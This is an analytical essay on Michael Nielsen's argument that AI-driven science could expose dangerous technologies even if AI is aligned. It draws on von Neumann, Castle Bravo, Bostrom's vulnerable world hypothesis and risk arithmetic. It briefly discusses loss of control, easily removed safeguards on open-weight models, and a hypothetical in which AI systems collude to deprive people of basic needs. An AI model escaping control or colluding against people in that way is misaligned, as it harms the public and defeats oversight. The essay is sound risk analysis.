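# Deep Understanding as Dual Use: Why More Capable AI May Expose the World to Dangerous Technologies Even If It Is Aligned

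## The argument and the terms it uses

Knowledge is dual use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Quantum mechanics, for example, underlies semiconductors and much of modern medicine, but also nuclear weapons. *Deep Understanding as Dual Use* argues that AI systems doing a large share of the world's science would speed up the discovery of dangerous technologies along with useful ones, even if every system obeyed its makers. If that is right, making AI systems obedient would not be enough to protect the world from what they help people discover.

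Michael Nielsen has made the fullest case for this argument. He is a research fellow at the Astera Institute who has worked on quantum computing and neural networks, and he attended OpenAI's founding meeting but declined any further part in the company. His *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) already contains the core of the argument, that human understanding is "always dual use". He wrote it as an interview with himself because he thought an ordinary essay would imply more confidence than the subject allows. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) examines how much power an AI system confers, whoever operates it.

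He brought these ideas together in *ASI existential risk* (2025), the text of a talk, which he published on 14 April with the subtitle "reconsidering alignment as a goal". He says the central point is old but its consequences are underappreciated. On 3 June he added a postscript after a friend asked him for the best critiques of his argument. *Which Future?* (2026), published on 17 February from a talk he gave at Astera three weeks earlier, condenses the case and gives more space to institutions and defences outside the AI system.

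### Terms

Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, is AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nielsen counts only tasks where "better" has a reasonably clear meaning and people are not already close to the best possible performance. This excludes noughts and crosses, and poetry is a borderline case. He also assumes that ASI would have considerable ability to act in the physical world. He takes no position on whether present language models are close to ASI.

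Alignment is work on an AI system itself to make it do what its developers or users intend and refuse what they forbid. Nielsen calls this technical alignment to distinguish it from wider uses of the word. The best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safeguards are measures, such as refusals, filters and limits on who may use a model, that stop it from giving dangerous help. Alignment and safeguards overlap because developers use alignment techniques to train refusals into a model.

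Loss of control is the scenario in which AI systems pursue their own ends and people can no longer stop or correct them. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system that works as they intend. Researchers usually treat the two separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and places loss of control among the malfunctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) also treats them as separate problems, each with its own research agenda. Its priorities for misuse include filtering training data and studying how much a model helps a would-be attacker, while for loss of control it calls for tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested. The division is practical, because the remedies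 differ, but Nielsen argues that it leaves something out.

### The argument in seven steps

Nielsen writes in prose and does not number his steps. In order, they run as follows.

1. Deep understanding of the world gives people control over it.
2. That control serves harm as well as benefit.
3. Some attainable technologies may be catastrophic and hard to defend against.
4. Capable AI speeds up the discovery of such technologies and lowers the skill needed to build them.
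5. Safeguards on single AI systems do not hold across all developers.
6. So catastrophe is possible with or without loss of control.
7. So alignment is a subsidiary goal: it is a means to making ASI safe for humanity, and it is not the whole of that task.

Few people would dispute that understanding brings control. The claim that this control can be used for both good and bad is also empirical, and Nielsen treats it that way. He thinks that whether deeper understanding produces more good than bad depends on the structure of our universe, and that logic cannot settle the question. He says only that good and bad uses have so far been thoroughly mixed.

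The third step is a judgement, a version of what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the vulnerable world hypothesis, and Nielsen acknowledges how little anyone can prove about it. He describes a detailed email exchange with an acquaintance he greatly respects. Nielsen thought the hypothesis likely true, the acquaintance thought it extremely unlikely, and neither could show the other to be wrong. He compares the debate to climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different toy models. Better models eventually settled that dispute, but the debate over the hypothesis faces an extra obstacle, which Nielsen had pointed out in 2023. Any route to catastrophe that people can already describe in detail can be found without superhuman intelligence, so the cases that would best support the argument are ones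 nobody can yet describe.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "may". It is easy to grant that a catastrophic technology may be attainable, and that is enough to reach the sixth step, which is only about possibility. But to justify prioritizing work on this danger, the chance must be large enough relative to other dangers, including loss of control, and here the argument relies more on Nielsen's intuition than on evidence.

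The claim about AI and discovery can be partly tested now. Researchers run uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without an AI system. For ASI there are only forecasts, and Nielsen is more cautious here than his conclusion suggests. Some problems may be too hard even for an ASI. Others need resources as well as intelligence, as when physicists had to build an enormous accelerator to find the Higgs boson. Still others need experiments. Even someone with a perfect theory of physics and unlimited computing power could not deduce that human bodies use DNA, because that is an accident of evolutionary history and has to be observed. Where accurate theories already exist, thought alone may go much further. Nielsen's example is public-key cryptography, a new phenomenon that was implicit in familiar ideas about computation. Discovery would therefore probably speed up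 more in fields like software than in fields that depend on laboratory experiments.

The solid evidence about safeguards covers one class of system, open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Casper and Mindermann describe the safeguards on these models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of weights as irreversible, and they put the models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Nielsen's claim is broader and covers everyone who will ever build ASI, including militaries and governments with their own ideas of what counts as safe. He expects safeguards to fail in general because to "understand reality as deeply as possible" is a simple goal with an objective target, while guardrails depend on social agreement that shifts and that many people reject. This is plausible, but it is a prediction about politics as much as about engineering,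 and it depends on many parties building ASI. Nielsen allows one exception, in which a single organisation with aligned ASI rises to totalitarian dominance.

In 2023 Nielsen listed four hopes: that no cheap and easy means of ending humanity exists; that if one does, ASI will not be able to develop it; that if ASI can, guardrails will keep people from learning it; and that if the guardrails fail, nobody will have both the desire and the ability to use it. He had strong doubts about all four, but catastrophe by this route requires every one of them to fail. If each failure were 70 per cent likely given the failures before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 per cent. Nielsen offers no such figure, and he dislikes the phrase "probability of doom" because he thinks it hides how far the outcome depends on what people choose to do.

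The last step calls alignment "subsidiary", which can mean two things. It may mean only that alignment serves a larger end, and nearly everyone would agree with that, including most people who work on alignment. It may also mean that alignment deserves less of the next researcher's time than other work. This second reading does not follow from the previous six steps without further claims about who already pays for alignment research and how that research affects the pace of AI development. Nielsen makes those claims too, and most of the disagreement with him is about them.

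### Why Nielsen rejects "you mean misuse"

People often respond to the argument by saying that Nielsen is worried about misuse, not about AI that acts on its own. He emphatically denies this in the body of the 2025 essay. In a footnote to the postscript, he grants that the paraphrase is in some sense literally true but says it misses the point, because how one approaches misuse strongly affects the danger of rogue AI, and vice versa. For example, an alignment technique that keeps a model under control also makes it a better product, so more people use it and the next model arrives sooner. In Nielsen's view, work against one danger can therefore increase the other.

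A second problem with the word "misuse" is that it suggests a bad user whom a filter should have stopped. A laboratory with good motives might use AI to work out how to control some natural process and publish the result, which someone else could later use to do harm without ever using an AI system. A filter would have had no reason to block the laboratory's request, because it was legitimate. Nielsen expects much of the harm from ASI to happen this way, as a side effect of collective progress that nobody can attribute to a single actor. He also thinks the danger extends beyond cultists and criminals. States and companies routinely compete for power over one another, and he expects that drive to push them towards dangerous capabilities as well.

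Nielsen replaces the usual division with the question of how much destructive power the system confers. In 2024 he observed that an entirely obedient ASI could do enormous damage in the service of a dictator or a doomsday cult, and that it matters little whether an ASI has an operator or operates itself. Loss of control is then the special case in which the AI system holds the power. He thinks the usual emphasis on this case has done harm by leading people who find rogue machines implausible to conclude that ASI poses no existential risk, and those who find them plausible to go into alignment research and neglect everything else.

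Nielsen describes rogue ASI as a kind of "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easily made technology that could end humanity or kill most people. But he concedes in the postscript that the first ASI will probably be extremely expensive, so it fits the description only if costs later fall, which he expects. A reader of the copy of *ASI existential risk* on LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk, raised a related objection, that AI systems running ordinary robots and infrastructure could collude to deprive people of basic needs without any new technology. Loss of control is therefore a special case of concentrated destructive power, but it is a special case of dangerous discovery only if the AI itself counts as the discovery.

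Another reader there made a more serious objection. Nielsen says that control is fundamental neither to whether ASI poses an existential risk nor to how to avert it. The reader accepted the first claim but rejected the second, arguing that the best course is to coordinate ASI's development among companies and nations if people can control it, and something quite different, such as a pause, if they cannot. This seems right, because the argument up to the sixth step does not depend on whether ASI stays under control, but a plan for dealing with the danger does.

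### What he does not say

Readers also took Nielsen to mean that nobody should align AI. He replies in the postscript that he didn't say this, and that the objection confuses having control over ASI with being safe from it. He compares alignment to arm strength for a strong swimmer who has weak arms and wants to reach the Olympics. The swimmer probably needs stronger arms, but training nothing else will lead to big biceps and a poor stroke. He says more directly in a footnote that safe ASI requires both aligned ASI and large changes in the rest of the world.

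This stems from a disagreement about what safety is. Bengio and colleagues define it in their glossary as a property of an AI system that is unlikely to cause harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. Nielsen holds that a system is only ever safe in a particular environment. He compares this to fire, which societies made safe by changing building materials, writing fire codes and setting up ways to detect and respond to fires, rather than by redesigning matches. In *Which Future?* he calls the equivalent work for ASI external alignment, which means making the world outside the system safe through institutions, infrastructure and defensive technology. He includes technical alignment in this larger task because "you still don't want AI systems going rogue".

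His practical advice has hardened over time. When he asked himself in a 2023 self-interview whether he opposed practical alignment work, he answered "No! Not exactly" and said he was torn, because the work is needed but also speeds up AI development. By June 2025 he was advising people to work on governance, on a pause or slowdown and on new institutions, and mostly not on alignment, which he regards as market-supplied safety that companies will pay for anyway. This advice is about where additional people should work, so he could still want existing alignment work to succeed, though he also believes that much of it has done damage.

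Casper and Mindermann share part of this reasoning. In 2026 they promoted societal resilience to a fourth area of research, arguing that growing misuse and malfunction had shown prevention to be insufficient. Most of their agenda still concerns the AI systems themselves, and they do not rank alignment below resilience.

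## Why understanding that gives control can serve harm as well as benefit

Seventy years before Nielsen's talk, the mathematician John von Neumann argued in *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955) that a technology's dangers and its benefits have the same source. He was then a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, and he wrote the essay for "The Fabulous Future", a *Fortune* magazine series that imagined America in 1980. According to The Free Press, his was the only article that did not share the series' cheerful tone.

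Von Neumann expected several developments within decades, including very cheap energy, automation, better communications and control of the climate. He thought all of them would be useful and could also serve destruction. His reasoning is clearest for the climate. People might one day warm a region by spreading a thin dark layer over its ice, or weaken a hurricane before it reached land. Doing this well would require predicting how the atmosphere would respond, and the same predictions would serve what he called climatic warfare. He concluded that the more useful such techniques are, the more they can destabilise the world, and that the danger comes from technological power itself rather than from any one perverse invention. His own work was an example. *Fortune*'s introduction to his essay noted that a computer he had created played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb and also improved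 scientists' understanding of the weather.

Von Neumann thought prediction was the main obstacle to controlling the climate. Meteorologists now forecast the weather far better than they could in 1955, but nobody can steer a hurricane. Similarly, plate tectonics explains earthquakes, volcanoes and mountain ranges without giving people control over them. People can use such knowledge to anticipate hazards more than to control them, and its uses are mostly good. Nielsen's argument is therefore about knowledge that gives people control over something powerful, which not all deep knowledge does.

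### The dial and its limits

Nielsen's rule of thumb is that someone who learns to turn a dial one way to improve an outcome can often turn it the other way to make the outcome worse. He applies this to gene therapy, in which doctors use a modified virus to carry a gene into a patient's cells. The developers of these therapies have to learn what makes a virus safe for the patient, which also teaches them something about what would make it less safe. The biological facts are the same in either case, and whether they do good or harm depends on how people use them.

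Understanding that helps people do good often helps them do harm too, but not always, because the two may require different knowledge. People could burn down houses long before they understood combustion, and foul wells long before they knew about bacteria, but curing infections reliably took a great deal of science. There are usually many more ways to break a complicated thing than to repair it. New understanding may therefore do more for repair than for damage, because the damage was already possible. Nielsen could answer that he is worried about damage on a scale that people cannot cause without such understanding. That seems fair, but then showing that a field gives people control over something is not enough to show that the field is dangerous, because the danger also depends on how large an effect that control allows.

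Nielsen points out another limit in a footnote. Nuclear weapons do not work like a dial, because they depend on a chain reaction, in which the splitting of one atomic nucleus causes others to split. If each reaction sets off *k* others on average, a single reaction leads to about *k*ⁿ reactions in the *n*th round. When *k* is 0.9, practically nothing is left after 100 rounds, but when *k* is 1.1, the hundredth round contains nearly 14,000 reactions and the number keeps growing. The process switches from dying away to growing as *k* passes 1, and someone who had only ever seen it die away would have little reason to expect an explosion.

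He therefore relies on the more general claim that deeper knowledge is further upstream of its applications, good or bad. This claim covers thresholds as well as dials, but it predicts less. A researcher can tell from a dial roughly what the corresponding harm would be, whereas the general claim implies only that some harm will probably turn up among the many applications.

### Quantum mechanics

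Quantum mechanics fits the upstream claim well. Physicists developed it in the early twentieth century to explain atoms and light, without any weapon or product in mind. Engineers needed its description of electrons in solids to make semiconductors and hence modern computers. Biologists built on its explanation of chemical bonds when they worked out the structure of large molecules such as proteins and DNA. Its description of particles inside the nucleus also helped physicists build nuclear weapons.

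Nielsen concludes that nobody could have had these benefits without the bad consequences. He asks whether humanity should have avoided quantum mechanics to avoid nuclear weapons. He grants that some people would say yes, but thinks this view is far from universal.

Quantum mechanics helped make the atomic bomb possible, but it did not make it inevitable. Chemists discovered nuclear fission by experiment in 1938, and nobody had deduced it from quantum mechanics. The United States then spent more than $20 billion in 2023 money on the Manhattan Project, according to Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). Engineers needed neither fission nor that project to invent the transistor. A world with computers and without nuclear weapons was therefore possible in principle, if governments had chosen not to build the weapons. But nobody could have developed semiconductors without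 some of the knowledge that nuclear weapons also require.

### Dangers that experts missed

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, about 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014). They had wrongly assumed that part of the fuel would be inert. Nielsen uses the test to show that nature can contain deadly possibilities that even outstanding scientists fail to anticipate. He contrasts it with a 1946 calculation in which physicists concluded that a thermonuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere and end almost all life on Earth. He is glad that physicists got this calculation right, rather than the one for Castle Bravo.

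The surprise was smaller than this account suggests. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, write that the yield was "not a total surprise". The designers had calculated that it could be this large, as an upper limit for safety planning, and had sent the figure to the scientists in charge eleven days before the test. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, had already told his staff to base their plans for personnel safety on an even larger explosion.

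Kunkle and Ristvet also reject the usual explanation of the fallout, which overexposed about 665 islanders to radiation. An explosion of the expected size would still have contaminated the inhabited atolls, because its cloud would have been nearly as high and wide. So the designers' best estimate was wrong by a factor of 2.5, but their range of uncertainty was about right, and most of the harm to the islanders did not depend on the error. The public outcry did at least some good, because it contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space, according to the Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*.

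A bigger problem with using Castle Bravo in this argument is that its designers went wrong because they understood too little. A physicist with a better grasp of the reactions would have predicted the yield. The same is true of Nielsen's other examples of dangers that people recognised too late, which are asbestos, DDT, leaded petrol and CFCs (the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer). The people who developed these products meant to help. These cases are good evidence that nature contains unpleasant surprises, but if anything they are reasons to want more understanding.

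The atomic bomb itself is a better example, because there the understanding created the danger. Admiral William Leahy, the most senior US military officer at the end of the Second World War, told President Truman that the bomb would never go off. Nielsen points out that Leahy, whose remark is often quoted as a failure of imagination, had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. The idea that a small amount of inert material could destroy a city seemed absurd to anyone who didn't know the new physics. Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein knew it, so they could warn President Roosevelt in detail years before anyone had built a bomb. Understanding made both the weapon and the early warning possible, although in this case the warning helped to start the American bomb project.

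### Why "it would already have happened" fails

One might think that somebody or something would already have stumbled on any easy route to catastrophe. Nielsen discusses this reply using Bostrom's "easy nukes", a thought experiment in which nuclear weapons are simple to make, and ice-nine. Ice-nine is a fictional form of water, from a novel by Kurt Vonnegut, that is solid at room temperature and freezes any water it touches. The argument is that if water could easily take this form, some molecules would have done so by chance during the Earth's history and the oceans would have frozen. The oceans have not frozen, so ice-nine must be impossible.

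Reasoning of this kind is sometimes sound. Physicists relied on it before they switched on the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. Cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth for billions of years with more energy than the machine could produce, so comparable collisions had already happened many times without destroying the planet.

When there are too many possibilities for more than a tiny fraction to have arisen by chance, the fact that one never has is almost no evidence that it is impossible. For example, a small protein might be a chain of 100 amino acids, each of one of 20 kinds, which gives 20¹⁰⁰ possible chains, or about 10¹³⁰. If a new chain had formed at every atom in the observable universe every nanosecond since the Big Bang, only about three in every trillion trillion of the possible chains would have formed by now.

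Someone who understands the system can instead rule out nearly all the possibilities without trying them and concentrate on the few that might do what they want. Nielsen argues that weapons usually come from better understanding that directs a search, rather than from chance. Natural selection is a partial exception because it also directs a search, but it favours whatever reproduces rather than whatever does the most damage, so it leaves many harmful possibilities untried.

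AI systems now do some of the directing. Models that predict protein structures have become useful for designing new proteins. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026), a survey of AI in science, describes groups of AI agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and refine the results, while the human scientist may do little more than set the objective and supervise.

Nielsen also imagines a planet whose inhabitants lack almost nothing but the understanding needed to destroy it. Its air is carbon dioxide, which puts out ordinary fires, and its sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. The inhabitants have never seen a fire and have no reason to think one possible. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen, so anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could set the whole planet alight. Nielsen has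 only roughly checked the chemistry, but the example still shows that a danger can depend on chance local conditions as well as on the laws of physics, since the same chemistry would be no great threat on Earth.

The size of the space of possible technologies also weakens Nielsen's argument somewhat, as he recognises. He thinks almost all possible technologies will never be invented, because even a very capable searcher can examine only a tiny part of that space. Somebody who understands the relevant science still has to look for a dangerous technology, or for something close to it, to find it. So what people decide to investigate can make a real difference to which dangers come to light.

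### How far "intrinsically" holds

Nielsen writes that deep understanding of reality is "intrinsically dual use", and von Neumann called the danger of technological power "intrinsic". It is unclear how strong a claim this is.

The claim that understanding can serve harm as well as benefit may mean that every piece of knowledge has a harmful use somewhere. Read this way, it is hard to refute but not much help in deciding what to worry about. Nobody can list all the uses that people will ever find. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet discovered a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity. Within five years, physicists who drew on relativity had built the atomic bomb, and number theory later became the basis of much of the encryption that armies use. Plate tectonics may also turn out to have some military use, but it would still be odd to guard it like nuclear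 physics.

A more modest reading is that nothing in the knowledge itself ties it to good ends. This is surely true of all knowledge, since a fact about how a protein works is the same whoever uses it. But we can't infer from this how much harm the fact can do, or how easily.

The argument depends on an intermediate claim, that deep knowledge generally gives people great power to do both good and harm. If "deep" means having many powerful applications, this is nearly true by definition. If it means explaining a great deal, the claim is a plausible generalisation about our universe, with exceptions. "Intrinsically" is too strong a word for that generalisation, and it fits badly with Nielsen's own view that the balance between good and bad ends is an empirical question.

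The evidence on that question so far favours science. For most of his life Nielsen believed that science is good on balance and that society should restrict only the plainly harmful applications, for example by banning leaded petrol but not the basic research behind it. He still thinks the benefits have mostly been worth the harm. Critics can reasonably cite this record against any suggestion that knowledge usually does more harm than good. But it is much weaker evidence about rare disasters, because people would see the same long run of benefits whether there was no catastrophic technology to find or nobody had found one yet.

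### From knowledge to weapons

Von Neumann called it a "pseudosolution" to pursue the safe specialities in science and technology and leave the dangerous ones alone. He thought the specialities are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would hold back the harmful ones. His evidence was that military secrecy had kept classified research separate from open research for only perhaps half a decade at a time. His conclusion may be too pessimistic as a general rule, because rival states work hard to learn each other's military secrets, and he accepted that officials had never meant the separation to last. Knowledge that few people want could stay obscure for longer.

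But specialities can combine. Nielsen describes "scientific dysergy", in which discoveries that are each moderately worrying add up to something much worse. He thinks the history of nuclear weapons illustrates this. Reviewers who judged each discovery on its own would probably not foresee the combined danger.

Knowing how a weapon works is also far from enough to build one. In the 1970s Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, remarked on how simple a bomb could be, and at least two people then worked out plausible designs. As far as anyone knows, nobody has built them. Nielsen thinks this may be because the nuclear states still control the necessary material fairly well.

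Skill and organisation matter too. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult founded in 1987, had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, some with scientific expertise. Its leaders ran chemical and biological weapons programmes and tried several times to use what they produced. By Nielsen's account, the attacks killed dozens of people and affected thousands, but all fell far short of what the cult wanted. Such work is difficult partly because it requires tacit skill, which people acquire through practice and cannot easily write down.

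Nielsen replies that overcoming these obstacles is partly a matter of intelligence. He expects ASI to reduce the expertise and resources that such projects need, increasing what he calls "the supply of apocalyptic competence". His argument is most convincing for expertise. Jedlička describes laboratories in which AI systems plan experiments and robots carry them out, which could turn some tacit skill into software. The argument is less convincing for materials. An AI system that explains nuclear physics perfectly does not give anyone fissile material, though a more capable one might find a cheaper way to make it. In biology, skill probably matters more than rare materials, so the obstacle is more likely to shrink as AI improves. In computing there may be hardly any obstacle, because someone who learns of a flaw in an encryption scheme, of the kind AI systems have begun to find, needs only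 a computer to exploit it.

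## When a technology is dangerous enough to threaten civilisation

If the obstacles to building such weapons disappeared, whether civilisation could cope would depend on how much damage one attack does, how many people could carry it out and how many of them would want to. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) sets out a framework for thinking about this. Nielsen regards it as the first in-depth analysis of an idea many people had already discussed.

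Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, because nobody can un-invent a technology. Humanity has drawn many balls, mostly white and none black. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck rather than careful policy. In the closest historical cases he finds, technologies ruined societies that had not invented them. European ships and weapons, for example, ruined the indigenous societies of the Americas.

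Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment supposes that when Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, a few ordinary materials would have been enough for a bomb. Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If a government had banned nuclear physics, expelled students would have speculated about the reason, and scientists abroad would have made the discovery anyway. Confiscating the materials would have been nearly hopeless because they would have been everywhere. Bostrom expects that extortionists, nihilists and the merely curious would have destroyed many cities. In his optimistic version, governments survive by imposing harsh surveillance and punishment, while in the pessimistic one, society collapses until nobody can assemble a bomb.

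In reality, a bomb requires material that is very difficult to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. But Szilard could not have known about this difficulty when he had the idea. The thought experiment is good evidence that secrecy and confiscation would fail against a weapon that was easy enough to make, though it gives no evidence that such a weapon is possible.

### The exact hypothesis

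The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point attain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom's name for that condition covers three features of the present world:

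- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to do things that over 99 per cent of the population strongly oppose.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

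Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (more than 1.2 billion people today) or world GDP falling by more than half for over a decade. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the danger would justify drastic remedies, chiefly far stronger policing and global governance. People who dislike surveillance might still accept a great deal of it to prevent the repeated destruction of whole regions. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which the outcome is extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects.

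The word "unless" means that the hypothesis could be true and civilisation could still survive by changing in time. A vulnerability can also end. For example, Bostrom says the danger from easy nukes would end if people found an affordable way to keep the explosions from doing unacceptable damage.

### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom's type-1 vulnerability, which easy nukes would create, exists when a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will very probably devastate civilisation with it. Ease and destructiveness can substitute for each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could produce a biological weapon in a year that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few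 years, because a single group would need to succeed only once.

In a type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have ordinary reasons to do so. Bostrom's example is a "safe first strike". By the mid-1960s both Cold War superpowers had nuclear forces that could survive an attack and retaliate, partly because submarines are hard to find. This made striking first much less tempting. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines are easy to track and missile launches are hard to detect. Each side would then have reason to attack before the other did, even if neither wanted a war.

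In a type-2b vulnerability, very many people each have a reason to do something slightly harmful, and the total harm is devastating even without such a powerful actor. Bostrom illustrates this with a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive to greenhouse gases that ordinary emissions warm the world by 15 or 20°C.

A type-0 vulnerability is an accident that follows almost automatically from a discovery. Bostrom's example is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter, which physicists think has a negligible chance of happening. He also requires that the people involved would have gone ahead even without any rivalry, because they wrongly thought the benefits outweighed the risk. Suppose the leaders of the Manhattan Project had found a 1 per cent chance that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and had tested it anyway for fear that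 Germany would build one first. Bostrom would class that as type-2a, because rivalry would have driven the decision.

AI-driven science could expose any of these vulnerabilities, but some more plausibly than others. Nielsen worries most about Type-1, because he expects AI to make dangerous technologies easier to find and build. Type-2a seems about as plausible, because the new technology need not be cheap. If a state used AI to find a way to track submarines, it would weaken the deterrent that has helped prevent nuclear war, even if nobody else could afford the technology. Bostrom lists AI among the fields that might produce such a black ball, along with biological weapons, very precise manufacturing and swarms of killer drones.

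AI could also help companies invent profitable processes whose harm builds up slowly, but governments usually have time to notice such harm and penalise those responsible. AI could make accidents either more or less likely. Faster science means more experiments under unprecedented conditions, but better theories also help researchers predict the results, which they failed to do at Castle Bravo.

Loss of control is classified by its cause rather than as a separate type. If developers built a dangerous ASI because they believed it was safe, and would have built it even without competitors, the disaster would be type-0. If they recognised the danger but feared that a rival would build it first, it would be type-2a. The distinction matters because better safety research might correct the mistaken belief but would not remove the rivalry.

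### How many people would have to be willing

Simple arithmetic shows how a type-1 vulnerability could appear quite suddenly. The expected number of successful attempts is the number of people able to make one, times the share of them who are willing, times the chance that an attempt succeeds. If one able person in a million is willing and every attempt succeeds, we should expect one successful attempt for every million people who are able. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million cannot be deterred, but nobody has measured the share.

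If the attempts are independent and the expected number of successes is *m*, the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare events occur, gives the chance of at least one success as 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

| People able | Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | about 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 1 million | 1 | about 63% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |

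The danger rises from unlikely in the top row to almost certain in the bottom row only because a thousand times as many people have the ability, not because people are more malicious.

The calculation assumes that people decide independently, whereas a real attack might inspire imitators or provoke a crackdown. It also assumes that able people are as likely to be willing as anyone else, although years of scientific training might select for people with more to lose. Finally, it treats the willing share as known. If that share were equally likely to be zero or one in 500,000, the average would still be one in a million, but with 10 million able people the chance of an attack would be about 50 per cent instead of over 99.99 per cent.

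The figures also leave out how much damage each success would do. If each one killed a million people, reaching Bostrom's threshold through deaths alone would take more than 1,200 successes, so even the bottom row would fall far short. The table describes a threat to civilisation only if a single success is enough to reach the threshold.

Finally, the table gives no time period. If 0.01 is the expected number of successes per year, the chance of at least one success passes 50 per cent after about 69 years. Bostrom's hypothesis has no deadline, so a small yearly risk could make it true in the long run even if the threat is not urgent.

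*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), by the physician John Sotos, presents a similar model that does include time. It assumes that *E* people or organisations can each end civilisation and that each has the same chance *P* of doing so in any year. The chance that civilisation survives *y* years is then (1 − *P*) to the power *Ey*, and the median survival time is roughly 0.7/(*E* × *P*) years. To estimate *E*, Sotos counted about 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one in ten million chance per year of using some future civilisation-ending technique, the median would be about 39 years, or about 390 years if the chance were ten times smaller.

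That count is probably far too high. Sotos says that *E* should include only people who could both obtain a weapon and deliver it on a large enough scale, and publishing papers doesn't show that someone could do either. By that standard, he puts *E* for nuclear weapons at about 2, the leaders of the United States and Russia, although far more people understand how the weapons work. He also notes that better defences would reduce *E*. His model is more useful for showing how quickly risk grows with the number of capable people than for predicting when civilisation will end.

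### Why fewer willing people may not help much

Halving the number of willing people roughly halves the risk only when the expected number of successes is small. In the top row of the table, the expected number falls from 0.01 to 0.005, and the risk falls by almost exactly half. In the bottom row, the expected number falls from 10 to 5, but the chance of at least one success only drops to about 99.3 per cent.

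Bostrom reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive a future black ball would be. It might take one attacker or thousands to devastate civilisation, and he suggests treating each tenfold range in the number of attackers as about equally likely.

Suppose the residual contains 10ᵏ people, and the number needed to cause devastation is equally likely to fall in any of the *k* orders of magnitude between 1 and 10ᵏ. Halving the residual prevents devastation only when the number needed lies between half the original residual and all of it. That range covers log₁₀ 2, or about 0.301, of the *k* orders of magnitude, so the risk falls by 0.301/*k*. This is about 10 per cent for *k* = 3 and about 5 per cent for *k* = 6. If one person in a million belongs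 to the residual, it has about 8,000 members worldwide, and halving it cuts the risk by just under 8 per cent.

This result depends on the assumption about orders of magnitude, which expresses ignorance rather than a finding. It also assumes that almost anyone can use the technology. Bostrom thinks a black ball might at first require specialised equipment, so for some years only people in certain laboratories could misuse it. Screening those people could reduce the risk considerably and allow time to develop other defences.

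In this calculation, halving the number of people able to commit mass murder has the same effect as halving the share of them who are willing. But ability can change much faster. A new tool could plausibly make a skill a thousand times more common, and nobody knows how to reduce people's willingness by anything like that much.

AI could also affect the other factors. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, divide the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into the rate of attempts, the rate of success and the severity. They judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise the first two. They are less sure about severity, because major physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. They say that these judgements are about direction, not size, and hold only if terrorist groups get access to sufficiently capable AI.

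### Aum Shinrikyo

The best-known evidence that some people want to end the world is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult whose weapons programmes fell far short of its aims. If nobody wanted this, as people sometimes object, the expected number of attempts would be zero however easy the weapons became to make. Nielsen recounts that the cult at first only predicted an apocalypse, which would begin in 1997 with a nuclear war between the United States and Japan and spare an elect group of its members. After the cult failed to win political power in 1990, its top leaders decided to bring the apocalypse about. They bought a sheep station in Australia to prospect for uranium.

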